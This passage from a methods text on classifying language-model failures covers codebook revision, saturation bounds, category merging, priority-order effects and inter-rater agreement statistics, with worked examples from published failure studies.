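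Failure sorting has the same problem. Three of the seven wrong answers from the start were sorted under "misread the task". Suppose a later batch contains many programs that compute the right value but output it in the wrong form, and the sorters create a category for them. The earlier answer that prints its result instead of returning it now belongs there, and the one that returns −1 instead of None probably does too. If nobody re-sorts the earlier cards, "misread the task" keeps three cards when it should have one, and the size of each pile depends on the order in which the sorters read the answers.

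Whenever Tambon and colleagues added or refined a category, they relabelled the affected programs from earlier rounds. This is faster than relabelling every program, but someone has to decide which ones are affected. Coders are likely to remember the programs that were hard to place and forget those that seemed to fit at the time.

Macklon and colleagues used a stricter rule for their 332 bug reports. Whenever the two sorters needed a new type during their joint card sort, they started again with the longer list. If a new type appears at card 200, the sorters look at all 200 again. This is a lot of work if new types keep appearing late, but it doesn't rely on the sorters' memory of earlier cards. A compromise is to relabel the obvious cases after each change and go through every card once more when the codebook is final.

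A category's meaning can also shift while its name stays the same. Comparing two coders' labels won't reveal this if both coders drift the same way, which is quite likely when they read the cards in the same order and meet after every batch. To catch it, a team can mix about 20 cards from the first batch into the last one, with the old labels hidden, and see how many labels change.

Revisions don't always improve criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and lay users wrote criteria before seeing any outputs and revised them afterwards. When revising, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, and some of their other concerns appeared less often. The participants may have learned what mattered, or the particular outputs they saw may have narrowed their attention.

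The first batch may therefore influence the codebook disproportionately, so it should be a random mix of tasks and models. Liu and colleagues drew their 50 pilot traces from one tool, the coding agent OpenHands, because its traces showed a broad range of failures. The pilot produced nine preliminary categories, and the final taxonomy for all three tools also has nine main ones. The paper doesn't show whether they are the same nine, but the main categories may have been largely settled before anyone studied the other two tools.

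### Who may change the codebook

Tambon and colleagues brought the whole team together for every new or refined category. This keeps the definitions consistent, but the coders have to wait for a meeting before they can use a new category.

Liu and colleagues built a web platform for their four annotators. It showed each step of a run with the agent's reasoning, its action and the tool's output. An annotator who found a failure that the codebook didn't cover could propose a new label, a deletion or a change of definition. The platform notified the others, and any of them could confirm the proposal immediately. All four reviewed proposals as they came in.

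This is faster, and a proposal form makes it easier to say that a card doesn't fit. But two of the four annotators were supposed to label each case independently, and if one proposes a new category because of a case, the other may be notified before reading that case. The paper also doesn't describe rechecking earlier cases after the categories change. A team could keep most of the speed by collecting proposals as people work and adopting them only between batches.

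The labellers in *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* used a similar but simpler process. They put anything that didn't fit into a pile called "Pending" and discussed it together. Such a pile works like a "none of these" option, and it grows when the codebook is inadequate. Here it led to one new subcategory, for syntax errors.

### Settling disagreements

After the separate readings, the team has to combine two sets of labels into one. The simplest way to resolve disagreements is for the two coders to talk. Often one has seen something the other missed, and they can settle the matter by looking at the relevant line. Liu and colleagues started this way, and less than 8% of cases remained in dispute after the pairs had talked. The group then discussed those cases, and a senior author with more than ten years of experience in program repair made the final decision.

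However, the more confident or senior person may win the argument for reasons unrelated to the card. Some conflicts also have no right answer because both labels fit.

A third person can settle such cases more quickly and will probably apply the same preferences each time. Tambon and colleagues used one when their coders could not agree. In the first stage of Macklon and colleagues' study, another author independently decided every case where only one of the two labellers had chosen a given type. Someone who reads the card without hearing the arguments adds a third opinion, so the final label has two votes out of three. Someone who joins the discussion has more information but may follow the more persuasive coder. Either way, their taste can affect many cards. Tambon and colleagues' coders had 75 conflicts, so some form of adjudication decided the labels of more than a fifth of the sample.

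All these methods stop only when the coders agree completely, so agreement after discussion is no evidence that the categories are clear. The labels from before the discussion are better for judging that, and Tambon and colleagues published theirs along with the coders' comments. It would also help to record why each conflict arose. If one coder misread the program, the codebook needs no change, but if both read it correctly and chose different categories, the definitions overlap and the same conflict will probably return in the next batch.

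### What the work costs

Tambon and colleagues needed about 108 person-hours for the whole process, including both readings and all meetings, or just under 20 minutes per program. Liu and colleagues spent about 100 hours on their 50 pilot traces, or two hours per trace, and another 620 hours on the 150 cases of the main study, or more than four hours per case.

The cards account for much of the difference. A card in the first study was a single Python function. In the second, it could be a long run by an agent, and the annotators had to find the step where the critical failure emerged, describe its causes and effects, and choose a label. They identified 342 failures in the 150 cases and sorted them into 25 subcategories. Someone planning a study of agents should therefore estimate the time needed from the length of the traces, and time a few before deciding how many to read.

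About half of the labelling time goes to the second reader. With one reader per case, Liu and colleagues could have covered roughly 300 of their 329 failed issues instead of 150. They would have seen more rare failures, but could not have told how much the labels depended on the reader. With only one reader in the study by Tambon and colleagues, more than a fifth of the programs would have had a label that the other coder disputed. A reasonable compromise is to have two people read every card until the codebook stops changing, and then have a second person read only a random sample. Agreement in the Tambon study didn't improve over the rounds, so it would be unwise to drop the second reader altogether.

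### When no new category appears

Most teams stop when they reach saturation, but researchers disagree on what the word means. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* collects several definitions. One is the point at which new data reveal no new category. Another is the point at which new data produce little or no change to the codebook, including its definitions. A third requires only that every code has appeared once in the sample, which nobody can verify without knowing all the codes in advance.

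Tambon and colleagues meet the first definition because they found no new categories in their last 200 programs. It is unclear whether they meet the second, because their table gives the number of new categories but not the number of revised definitions.

A run of cards without a new category puts a limit on how much a taxonomy can be missing. Let m be the combined share of all failures whose type is not yet in the codebook. If the cards are independent, the chance that 200 in a row contain no such failure is (1 − m)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

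m = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The upper bound on the combined share of failures in missing types is roughly 3 divided by the number of cards. For 200 cards, that is 1.5%. If the missing types together made up more than that, a run of 200 cards without any of them would be quite unlikely. The sample came from 1,997 faulty programs, so 1.5% is about 30 programs, which could be one missing type with 30 programs or thirty types with one each.

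The bound gets looser if several cards come from the same task. If that makes the 200 cards only as informative as 100 independent ones, the bound doubles to about 3%. It is also slightly too low because the run starts at the last new category, a point known only from the results.

Teams can't use stopping rules from interview research unchanged. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule under which researchers analyse an initial set of interviews, say ten, and stop once a fixed number of further interviews, say three, yields no new theme. A long interview can touch on dozens of themes, whereas most cards show only one or two errors. After three cards with nothing new, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 63%.

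Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) propose a more flexible approach in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*. The care home study *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* explains how it works. Researchers count the codes in a base set of interviews, then count the new codes in each following run of a fixed number of interviews. They divide the number of new codes by the number in the base set, and often take a result of 5% or less as a sign of saturation.

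With the pilot as the base and each batch as a run, Tambon and colleagues would have scored 12.5% in rounds 1 and 2, with one new category each time against eight in the base, and 0% in round 3. They could have stopped after 183 programs. But by then they had read only 50 programs since the last new category, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of unseen types. The threshold also becomes easier to meet as the codebook grows. With 25 codes in the base, a run that reveals one new code scores 4% and passes. For failure cards, it seems better to choose a tolerable share of unseen types and calculate the length of the run from that. A bound of 1% takes about 300 consecutive cards without a new category.

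Liu and colleagues also report saturation, because the 150 cases of their main study required no categories beyond "the refined Stage-1 codebook". If the last refinement came before those cases, the bound is 2%. But annotators could propose changes throughout the main study, and the paper doesn't say when the last one was adopted. If the refinements continued to the end, the claim means only that the finished codebook fits the cases used to finish it, which would be true of almost any taxonomy. A table of new and revised categories by batch would have shown when the changes stopped.

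### Would the coders notice a new type?

The 1.5% bound also assumes that the coders would have recognised a new type of failure when they saw one, and this assumption is harder to check. Someone with ten categories and many programs to sort may put an unfamiliar failure in the closest category, especially if the categories are broad. "Misinterpretation", the most common label in the study by Tambon and colleagues, could cover many kinds of error.

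The bound rises if coders recognise only some of the new types they meet, to 3% if they recognise half and to more than 7% if they recognise one in five. It also rises if they need to see three similar failures before they create a category. A single type could then make up about 3% of all failures and still have a 5% chance of appearing fewer than three times in 200 cards.

The data from Tambon and colleagues suggest that this did happen, at least early on. "Non-prompted consideration" became a category only in round 2, after the coders had finished 83 programs, but it accounts for 8.15% of the buggy code in the final taxonomy. At that rate, the first 83 programs should have contained about seven examples, and the chance that they contained none is less than one in a thousand. Unless the early batches differed systematically from the others, the coders had probably seen several examples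 and given them other labels before they recognized the pattern.

The procedure worked here, since the coders noticed the pattern and went back to relabel the affected programs. But if they needed about seven examples to notice a pattern, one that occurs in 2% of programs would have gone unnoticed for around 340 cards, more than the whole sample.

In *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code*, the labellers originally put programs that missed a special case under "partially wrong logic". They sorted all 492 programs this way, with a pile for misfits available for 296 of them, and created a subcategory for special cases only after survey participants suggested it. In the taxonomy of Tambon and colleagues, "missing corner case" is the second most common category. Neither choice is necessarily wrong, but the misfit pile could not have revealed the missing subcategory, because these programs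 already fit under "partially wrong logic".

Outsiders can help find such gaps, depending on what they see first. Tambon and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers, who read descriptions and examples of the ten categories and could then mention others in a comment field. Tambon and colleagues write that the respondents reported no new patterns, but some described code that used outdated functions. One remarked that this was "not necessarily hallucinating", since the model had learned from an older version of the software. The paper includes a discussion of such cases but no category for them. A category would probably be useful to someone trying to reduce these errors, because the remedy can be as simple as telling the model which version to use.

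People who have already read ten categories will tend to think in terms of them. In the survey for *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code*, the 58 participants first answered an open question about the problems they had encountered, and then saw the taxonomy. This order gave them a better chance of naming a problem outside the taxonomy, though they still had to rely on memory.

A more direct test is to label new failures. Macklon and colleagues took 50 bug reports from a commercial children's game that they had not used to build their taxonomy. Two authors labelled the reports independently and needed no new types. The different source made this a useful check, but with 50 reports the upper bound on the share of such reports that would need a new type is still nearly 6%, and the labellers had made the categories themselves.

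Pitre and colleagues avoided that last problem by asking annotators to describe 200 failed debates before they saw the taxonomy. Of the errors they named, 1.9% fitted none of the broad categories and 6.6% fitted none of the fine labels. The taxonomy came from all 3,211 failed debates, including the 200 in the test, so adding more cards would not have covered the missing errors. The test still depends on someone deciding whether each description matches a label, and a generous judge will find a match for nearly everything. The judge should be someone who didn't build the taxonomy.

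## Merging categories and placing failures that fit several

After sorting all the cards, sorters usually have more piles than they can use. Some piles hold two or three cards, another may hold half the sample, and a few overlap. Merging and splitting piles can change which weakness looks largest, even if nobody rereads the cards. The rule for placing a failure that fits several categories can also change this.

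### Reasons to merge or split

Sorters merge two piles because the failures share a symptom, a cause or a remedy, because the piles are small, or because reviewers keep confusing them. These reasons often conflict. Among the seven wrong answers from the start, the one that fails on an empty list and the one that calls a nonexistent function share a symptom, because both crash. But a check for undefined names would catch the second before the program runs, while catching the first requires a test with an empty list. The answer that starts its running maximum at 0 looks different to a user but has the same cause as the crash on an empty list, and an instruction to try unusual inputs might prevent both.

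When the aim is to improve the model, it is usually most practical to merge piles that call for the same remedy. The taxonomy of Liu and colleagues has two categories for repair tools that follow a misleading bug report. In "issue misleading" the tool edits the wrong part of the code, and in "issue interference" it writes a flawed fix. Someone who plans to warn the tool about unreliable bug reports could merge the two, unless they also want to know at which stage repairs go wrong. If the warning prevented only one of the errors, they would have good reason to split the categories again.

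A category's small size alone is a weak reason to merge it with another. In their study of web graphics bugs, Macklon and colleagues kept a category for wrong colours and fonts that covers 1% of the sample, or about three reports. With so few reports, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, so the category is useless for comparisons. It is still useful to someone developing tests, because a test for wrong colours differs from a test for misplaced objects. A team can keep such a category in the codebook and combine it with others only in a chart.

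It also helps to check whether two piles differ in something the sorters didn't use to make them. Macklon and colleagues compared how long developers took to close each type of report. The median was 4 days for problems connecting the graphics to the rest of the page, 8 for visual problems and 48 for problems with browsers and web servers. Some of these groups are small, so the medians are imprecise, but they suggest that the categories matter to developers. A study of model failures could compare how often a second attempt succeeds in each pile. If two piles don't differ in anything people can measure or act on, merging them loses little information.

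### Symptoms and causes in the same list

Every failure has both a symptom and a cause, so a list that includes "crash" and "missed special case" at the same level gives many cards two correct places. The list has to be divided into symptoms and causes, because better definitions won't remove the overlap.

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* uses two separate taxonomies for its 705 user reports, one with 33 specific symptoms and one with 27 specific causes. Each report gets a label from both. Cross-tabulating the broader groups shows how they relate. Three of the causes looked like this:

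| Cause | Crash | Hang | Wrong output | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software or systems | 149 | 4 | 67 | 9 |
| Wrong settings | 72 | 4 | 63 | 2 |
| Faulty text processing | 10 | 0 | 41 | 0 |

In a single mixed list, 149 reports would fit both "crash" and "incompatible software or systems". If the reviewers filed them all under "crash", the incompatibility count would fall from 229 to 80, and the most common cause in the study would look fairly minor.

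The cross-tabulation also helps with diagnosis. Incompatibility accounts for 35% of crashes. Faulty text processing, meaning errors in the code that converts text into units the model can read and back again, accounts for 17% of wrong outputs but only 2% of crashes.

Symptom and cause labels that sound alike can cover very different numbers of reports. In 54 reports the symptom was a graphics processor running out of memory, but too little graphics memory was the root cause of only 22 reports in the whole study. At least 32 of the 54 crashes must have had another cause, so buying a processor with more memory would have been the wrong advice for them, or at least not the obvious remedy.

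Abdollahi and colleagues, who studied how models predict the output of programs, used different criteria to define their nine failure categories. "Computation errors" refers to the type of operation that went wrong, "misreporting final output" to when it went wrong, and "lack of verification" to something the model failed to do. In one trace, Claude had to find the largest prime factor of 13,195 and stopped at 2,639, which divides the number but isn't prime. The researchers classified this as lack of verification, but it could also be a control flow error because the loop ended too early.

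Another model counted 96 elements in a list of 100. The taxonomy lists this as a computation error, although its definition of "input misread" includes confusing the length of the input. Either label is reasonable, so a second team could easily choose "input misread".

### What merging does to a ranking

In a table, Abdollahi and colleagues list the number of failures in each category by model, dataset and input type, leaving out the deliberately invalid inputs. The counts add up to 1,400, which is 24 fewer than they report elsewhere for the same inputs. The last column groups the categories by the remedy they suggest.

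| Category | Failures | Share | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation errors | 670 | 47.9% | Calculation tool |
| Indexing errors | 127 | 9.1% | Calculation tool |
| Misreporting final output | 116 | 8.3% | Stricter input and output handling |
| Skipping statements | 113 | 8.1% | Program analysis |
| Lack of verification | 99 | 7.1% | Checking |
| Input misread | 97 | 6.9% | Stricter input and output handling |
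| Control flow errors | 89 | 6.4% | Program analysis |
| Misjudging built-in functions | 55 | 3.9% | Running the function |
| Hallucination | 34 | 2.4% | Checking |

According to the paper, computation errors are the most common, followed by control flow errors and indexing errors, but control flow errors come seventh in its table. The stated order would be right if skipped statements counted as control flow errors, because the two categories together contain 202 failures. The mistake might come from an earlier grouping that combined them, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

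One could reasonably merge indexing errors, skipped statements and control flow errors, because in all three the model loses its place in the program by taking the wrong element, leaving out a step or following the wrong branch. The merged category would have 329 failures (23.5%) and clearly rank second.

The merger also makes a difference between the models easier to see. The merged category covers 35% of failures for Claude 4 Sonnet and 11% for OpenAI's model (both from 2025). Before the merger, the difference was spread across three smaller categories. But the merger hides that indexing errors make up about half of Gemini's share of the category, while skipped statements are the largest part of Claude's.

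Grouping failures by remedy instead puts indexing errors with computation errors, since a calculation tool could help with both. Together they account for 797 failures, or 57%. The next largest groups are stricter handling of input and output, with 213 failures, and program analysis, with 202. Indexing errors can't be counted in both places, so the analyst has to choose between grouping failures by what the model was doing and grouping them by what would help it.

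Splitting a category, by contrast, can move its parts below other categories in the ranking. The taxonomy divides computation errors into six subcategories: basic arithmetic, type conversion, operations on individual bits, counting, the representation of decimal numbers, and special values such as infinity. The paper gives no counts for them, but if the 670 failures were spread evenly, each subcategory would have about 112, and indexing errors, misreported outputs and skipped statements would all rank higher.

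The real distribution is probably uneven, and a subcategory would need only 128 failures to be the largest. Basic arithmetic may well have that many, but even then the largest category might hold 10% or 20% of the failures instead of nearly half. The finding that computation errors dominate is useful to someone who wants to connect a calculator to the model, but the category is too broad for someone writing training exercises, who needs to know which computations fail.

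### Better agreement without better judgement

Merging is probably most tempting when reviewers confuse categories, because it immediately improves the agreement figures. Suppose two reviewers label 100 wrong answers with three of the causes from the first example.

| | B: misread the task | B: missed a special case | B: faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: misread the task** | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| **A: missed a special case** | 10 | 25 | 2 |
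| **A: faulty logic** | 1 | 1 | 25 |

The reviewers agree on the 75 cards along the diagonal. Of the 25 disagreements, 20 are between "misread the task" and "missed a special case". If the team merges these two categories into "understanding the task", those 20 disagreements disappear and agreement rises from 75% to 95%, even though the reviewers' judgements haven't changed.

Merging categories can never lower percentage agreement, because two reviewers who chose the same narrow category will also share the broader one. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected from guessing, but this doesn't solve the problem, and kappa rises from 0.62 to 0.87 in this example. If the team merged "missed a special case" with "faulty logic" instead, kappa would fall to 0.52.

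*Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) shows that there are always some merges that raise kappa and others that lower it. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) shows that S, another agreement measure, rises when a team combines categories that reviewers often disagree on. A team can therefore usually reach a respectable agreement figure if it keeps merging categories.

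The table can also help decide whether the merger is justified. For 70 cards, both reviewers chose one of the two confusable categories. If they had been guessing between the two, they would have agreed on about 35 of those cards. They agreed on 50, so they could partly tell the categories apart. A clearer rule for special cases might resolve many of the 20 disagreements and keep a distinction that matters for the remedy. If they had agreed on only 35, merging would have lost almost no information.

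Macklon and colleagues reported how agreement between labellers changed when two categories, "data presentation" and "GUI structure and aesthetics", were merged into "visual". Both categories came from a taxonomy of ordinary program windows. The distinction didn't work for web graphics, because the same drawing area can hold both the data and the buttons. Of the reports that at least one labeller marked as data presentation, both did so for 36%. The figure was 25% for GUI structure and 57% for the merged category. Kappa was 0.37 for data presentation and about 0.28 for GUI structure, and it rose to 0.54 after the merger.

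The labellers gave a good reason for this merger. Still, they disagreed about whether a report was visual in 76 cases, slightly more than the 71 disagreements over GUI structure alone. The improvement came mainly from counting a report as an agreement when one labeller had chosen one of the two old categories and the other labeller had chosen the other.

The team then split the merged category again by what looks wrong on the screen: blurred or distorted objects, wrong positions, objects that should be hidden, and wrong colours or fonts. When the same two people later labelled 50 reports from a commercial game, their agreement was considerably higher on nearly every category. Part of the improvement may come from their having defined the new categories together, but the higher agreement is better evidence than the rise to 0.54 because it required new judgements. A team that merges categories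 should report agreement on the original cards before and after the merger, then have the reviewers label new cards with the final list.

### Failures with more than one cause

Some failures have more than one cause, even after categories are merged. For example, an eighth attempt at the second-largest-number task might start its running maximum at 0, ignore the word "distinct" and print the result instead of returning it. How the team labels this failure depends on its rule for failures that fit several categories.

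| Rule | Label for this answer |
|---|---|
| All that apply | Missed a special case, misread the task |
| First error in the code | Missed a special case |
| Main error | Depends on the reviewer |
| Ordered tests, starting with "misread the task" | Misread the task |

Recording every label that applies to a failure preserves the most information. But it takes longer, gives reviewers more ways to disagree, and makes percentages harder to interpret. If 100 failures receive 150 labels and 45 of these are "misread the task", that category appears in 45% of failures but makes up 30% of the labels. If one study reports the first figure and another reports the second, readers may see a difference where none exists.

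Annotators in the study by Liu and colleagues could assign several categories to one failure, and the paper reports 342 failure instances in 150 software issues. This ratio doesn't show that failures typically had more than one label, because up to three tools had failed on each issue, and their success rates imply about 336 failed runs in such a sample. The 342 instances could be labels, in which case nearly every run had just one, or they could be failed runs, some with several labels. Reporting the numbers of failed runs, labels, and runs with two or more labels would have settled this.

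Labelling only the first error avoids counting one mistake several times when each step depends on the previous one. If a model gets a variable wrong on line 3, everything it derives from that variable may be wrong too, and counting those errors separately would exaggerate the problem. But the rule also undercounts errors that tend to happen late. Liu and colleagues found an error in the testing and revision stage in about half of the failed issues for each of their two agents. Under a first-error rule, runs that had also gone wrong while locating or repairing the bug would no longer count towards that half, so this last stage would look much less troublesome even though the agents had behaved the same way.

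Most readers want to know the main error, but reviewers need a way to identify it. They can repair a single error and see whether the answer becomes correct, which works well when one error is responsible. In the eighth attempt, no single repair is enough, because the program would either still print its result or still compute the wrong one, so a reviewer who has to pick a main error there is expressing a preference.

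Abdollahi and colleagues came close to running this test. For 439 failures labelled as computation errors, they gave the model the correct result of the calculation it had got wrong and asked it to continue. It still failed in 181 cases. Some of those traces also had errors in loops or branches that the correct result couldn't repair, and in others the model made a new mistake or didn't use the result properly. The single label had hidden some of these errors. Running a similar test on a few dozen cards from each large category would be useful before claiming that the category causes the failures in it.

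Macklon and colleagues first allowed several labels per report, then agreed through discussion on one main symptom for each. They acknowledge that their final categories aren't fully exclusive, since some reports from the commercial game needed more than one. That seems acceptable for a taxonomy meant to suggest directions for testing. It would be a bigger problem if someone ranked models by the share of reports in each category, because consistently favoring one symptom over another could move many reports between categories.

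### When the order of the tests decides the result

The remaining method is to ask a series of questions in a fixed order and assign the first category that fits. It is quick and always produces exactly one label. Beesetty measured how much the order can matter, using the failures of twelve models on math word problems in eleven languages.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each solution for three types of error, and for each type it either quoted evidence from the text or wrote "none". In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misapplies it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are correct but a later mistake carries through the rest. In "format instability", the required formatting breaks down. A simple program then used the evidence to give each failure one label, testing for collapse first. Failures with no evidence of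 any type went into a leftover category.

Under this procedure, collapse was the most common failure in every model. When Beesetty tested for drift first and changed nothing else, drift became the most common in eleven of the twelve models. The order mattered because 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one type, and 761 of those had evidence for both collapse and drift.

| Evidence in the failure | Share of failures | Label if collapse comes first | Label if drift comes first |
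|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26.4% | Collapse | Collapse |
| Drift only | 14.9% | Drift | Drift |
| Both | 49.2% | Collapse | Drift |
| None | 8.5% | Leftover | Leftover |

(The remaining 1% or so involve format instability.)

The tests for the three types that have their own can be applied in six orders. The position of the leftover category doesn't matter, because it only receives failures that match nothing else. Across the six orders, collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Collapse was the largest category in three orders and drift in the other three.

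These limits are easy to calculate without trying every order. A category tested first receives every failure that has evidence for it, and a category tested last receives only those with no other evidence:

highest share − lowest share = share of failures that fit this category and at least one other

For collapse, this is 76.4% − 26.4% = 50.0%. Ten categories could be ordered in more than three million ways, but two counts per category would still give the full range.

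The order can also reverse a comparison between models. When collapse is tested first, it accounts for 90.2% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures, the highest share of the twelve models, and 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's, the second lowest. When drift is tested first, Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest share of collapse, at 51.6%, and Neural-Chat-7b has the second lowest, at about 18% (calculated by subtracting the overlapping cases). The order could therefore change which model someone chooses if they want one that rarely drops conditions.

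(Claude Sonnet 5 was also the inspector. Only 10.9% of its own failures had evidence for more than one type, compared with at least 30.5% for every other model. Its failures may really be easier to classify, or it may interpret its own solutions differently.)

Recording collapse and drift as separate labels is better than merging them, even though 49.2% of failures have both. Collapse appears in 76.4% of failures and drift in 64.7%, so two unrelated labels would coincide in about 0.764 × 0.647 = 49.4% of them, almost exactly the observed share. The inspector was no more likely to find drift in a failure with collapse than in one without it. The labels overlap because both are common, and they seem to describe separate properties. A merged category would cover about 90% of failures, so readers would learn very little from it.

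The exact numbers may not carry over to other studies. All the problems came from eight basic templates, and the inspector was told to look for every type of error in every solution, which may have led it to find too many. Four very weak models produced nearly half of the failures. Without them, the overlap falls to 38.7%, but the share of collapse could still vary from about 30% to 69%. The mechanism applies to any taxonomy that uses ordered tests and has overlapping categories.

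Category definitions can also imply an order. Under the classification prompt that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) used in *Agents' Last Exam*, the language model must choose "domain knowledge gap" whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake. "Wrong strategy" covers only wrong methods that don't result from ignorance of the domain, and the "execution" categories require that the approach was sound. Each definition excludes the previous ones, so a failure with several causes goes to the earliest category that fits, even though the prompt has no explicit instruction to test one category before another.

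The categories also mix symptoms and causes. An agent that stops early because it doesn't know the necessary software fits both "incomplete/abandoned" and "domain knowledge gap", and the wording of the prompt favours the knowledge gap. Yet that category accounts for only 25% of the published results despite the broad question about experts, so the language model evidently applied a narrower, unwritten rule. Sun and colleagues report results for only this version of the prompt, so the effect of the order is unknown.

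Sun and colleagues' conclusion that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck also depends on merging two categories. They add "approach" errors, which make up 47% of the classified failures, to "understanding" errors, which make up 31%. But their prompt defines an approach error as one where "the agent understood the domain but chose the wrong plan", so the approach errors are evidence of poor planning, and only the understanding errors are evidence of missing domain knowledge.

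A smaller change raises the "execution" category from 18% to 22%. The prompt lists failures to operate graphical programs under "infrastructure", but the results include them in "execution".

### Making the choices visible

The first thing to publish is a table of how often categories occur together, with one row and one column per category. Each cell gives the number of failures that carry both labels. Each category also needs a total for the failures that carry its label and another for those that carry only its label. Dividing these totals by the number of failures gives the highest and lowest share the category could have under any priority order. The pairwise cells can't replace the second total, because a failure with three labels appears in several of them. All of this takes almost no extra work if the reviewers have already recorded every label that applies.

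Beesetty replaced the original ranking with the share of failures that showed any evidence of collapse, which doesn't depend on the order. It ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models. (This still relies on the inspector to recognise collapse correctly, and native speakers often disagreed with it.)

If a study needs a single label, it should record every category that fits a failure before applying the tie-break rule. A short script can then try other priority orders without anyone rereading the cards. If the largest category stays the same, the ranking is fairly robust to the choice of order. If it changes, the paper should report the range of results. When the order is part of a prompt, as in *Agents' Last Exam*, the team has to rewrite the definitions and run the language model again. Rerunning it on a random sample of 100 failures would probably be enough to reveal a large effect.

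Readers also need the history of the mergers and splits. For the invented example with 100 cards, one entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | "Misread the task" and "missed a special case" became "understanding the task" |
| When | After both reviewers had labelled all 100 cards |
| Reason | 20 of 25 disagreements were between these two categories |
| Agreement on the same cards | 75% before, 95% after |
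| Agreement on new cards | Not yet measured |
| Original labels | Kept in the data |

The last row matters most because anyone can merge narrow categories later in a spreadsheet, but splitting a broad one means going back to the cards. For example, a reader of the study by Abdollahi and colleagues can combine its categories in any way, but would have to re-examine the 670 computation errors to find out how many were simple arithmetic.

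## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Many failure studies report a single number as evidence that their labels are reliable, usually Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two reviewers' labels for the same cards agree beyond chance. Kappa depends on how common each category is, which cards the reviewers labelled and whether they had already discussed them, so two studies can report the same value for work of very different quality.

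### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

pₒ = cards with the same label from both reviewers / all cards

Suppose reviewers A and B each read 100 wrong answers and decide whether each one belongs under "misread the task". They do this with two sets of cards, one in which the error is common and one in which it is rare.

| | Common error | Rare error |
|---|---|---|
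| Both answer yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both answer no | 45 | 85 |
| Only A answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |

With the rare error, two people who barely looked at the cards could also have agreed on most of them, simply by answering no nearly every time. Kappa takes this into account:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same totals of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. In the first set both reviewers answer yes half the time, so pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In the second set both answer yes 10% of the time, so pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

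*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a methods guide, describes high raw agreement with a low kappa as a side effect of one dominant category and "not necessarily poor coding". That description is fair to the reviewers here, who disagreed about ten cards in each set. But the low kappa is still a concern for anyone who wants to use the rare category. Of the 15 cards that at least one reviewer put under the rare error, only five were put there by both. If a developer used A's ten cards for that error to rewrite the model's instructions, B would dispute five of them, compared with five out of 50 for the common error.

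### Coefficients for other situations

Cohen's kappa compares two particular reviewers, but many teams have more. Fleiss' kappa handles any number of reviewers by counting agreement over all possible pairs. *Rating experiments in forestry* explains the method for people marking trees. If three reviewers are unanimous on 85 cards and split two to one on the other 15, all three pairs agree on each of the 85 and one of the three pairs agrees on each of the 15. The average agreement is (85 + 15/3) / 100, or 90%, which goes into the same formula as before.

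*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which assumes that the same two people labelled every item. The study drew random pairs of annotators from a team of six, so Fleiss' kappa would have suited it better.

Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing or when some cards had more reviewers than others. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

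α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Its other advantage is that the analyst can decide how serious each disagreement is. This makes no difference for most failure categories, since "misread the task" is no closer to "faulty logic" than to "missed a special case", but it matters when the labels have an order. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025), in *Code Red!*, had three people label 1,000 model responses to harmful programming requests on a four-step scale from refusal to full compliance. Confusing neighbouring steps on this scale is a smaller mistake than confusing the two ends. They used alpha for the group of three and weighted kappa for each pair. Weighted kappa, which Cohen proposed in 1968 according to *Beyond kappa* (1999), counts near misses as partial agreement.

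Liu and colleagues could have used a weighted measure of agreement for the step at which the decisive failure emerged in an agent's run. Ordinary kappa treats two annotators who pick steps 12 and 13 as disagreeing just as much as two who pick steps 12 and 40. The paper doesn't mention weighting, so its figure may understate how close the annotators came.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for the problem of the rare category. Cohen's formula assumes that chance could account for agreement on any card. Gwet assumes that reviewers guess only on cards they find difficult, which makes agreement by luck much less likely when one answer dominates. For a yes-or-no question, with π as the average share of yeses:

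pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

For the rare error this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 instead of 0.82, and the coefficient doubles.

| Measure | Common error | Rare error |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

AC1 better reflects how carefully the reviewers worked, while kappa better reflects whether the rare category is usable. A team should choose its coefficient before labelling, because calculating both and publishing only the higher one misleads readers. It should also publish the four counts for each category, which fit on one line and let anyone calculate the other statistics.

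### How far the number could be off

Kappa comes from a sample of cards, and another sample would give a somewhat different value. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. An approximate formula is:

standard error ≈ √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n) / (1 − pₑ)

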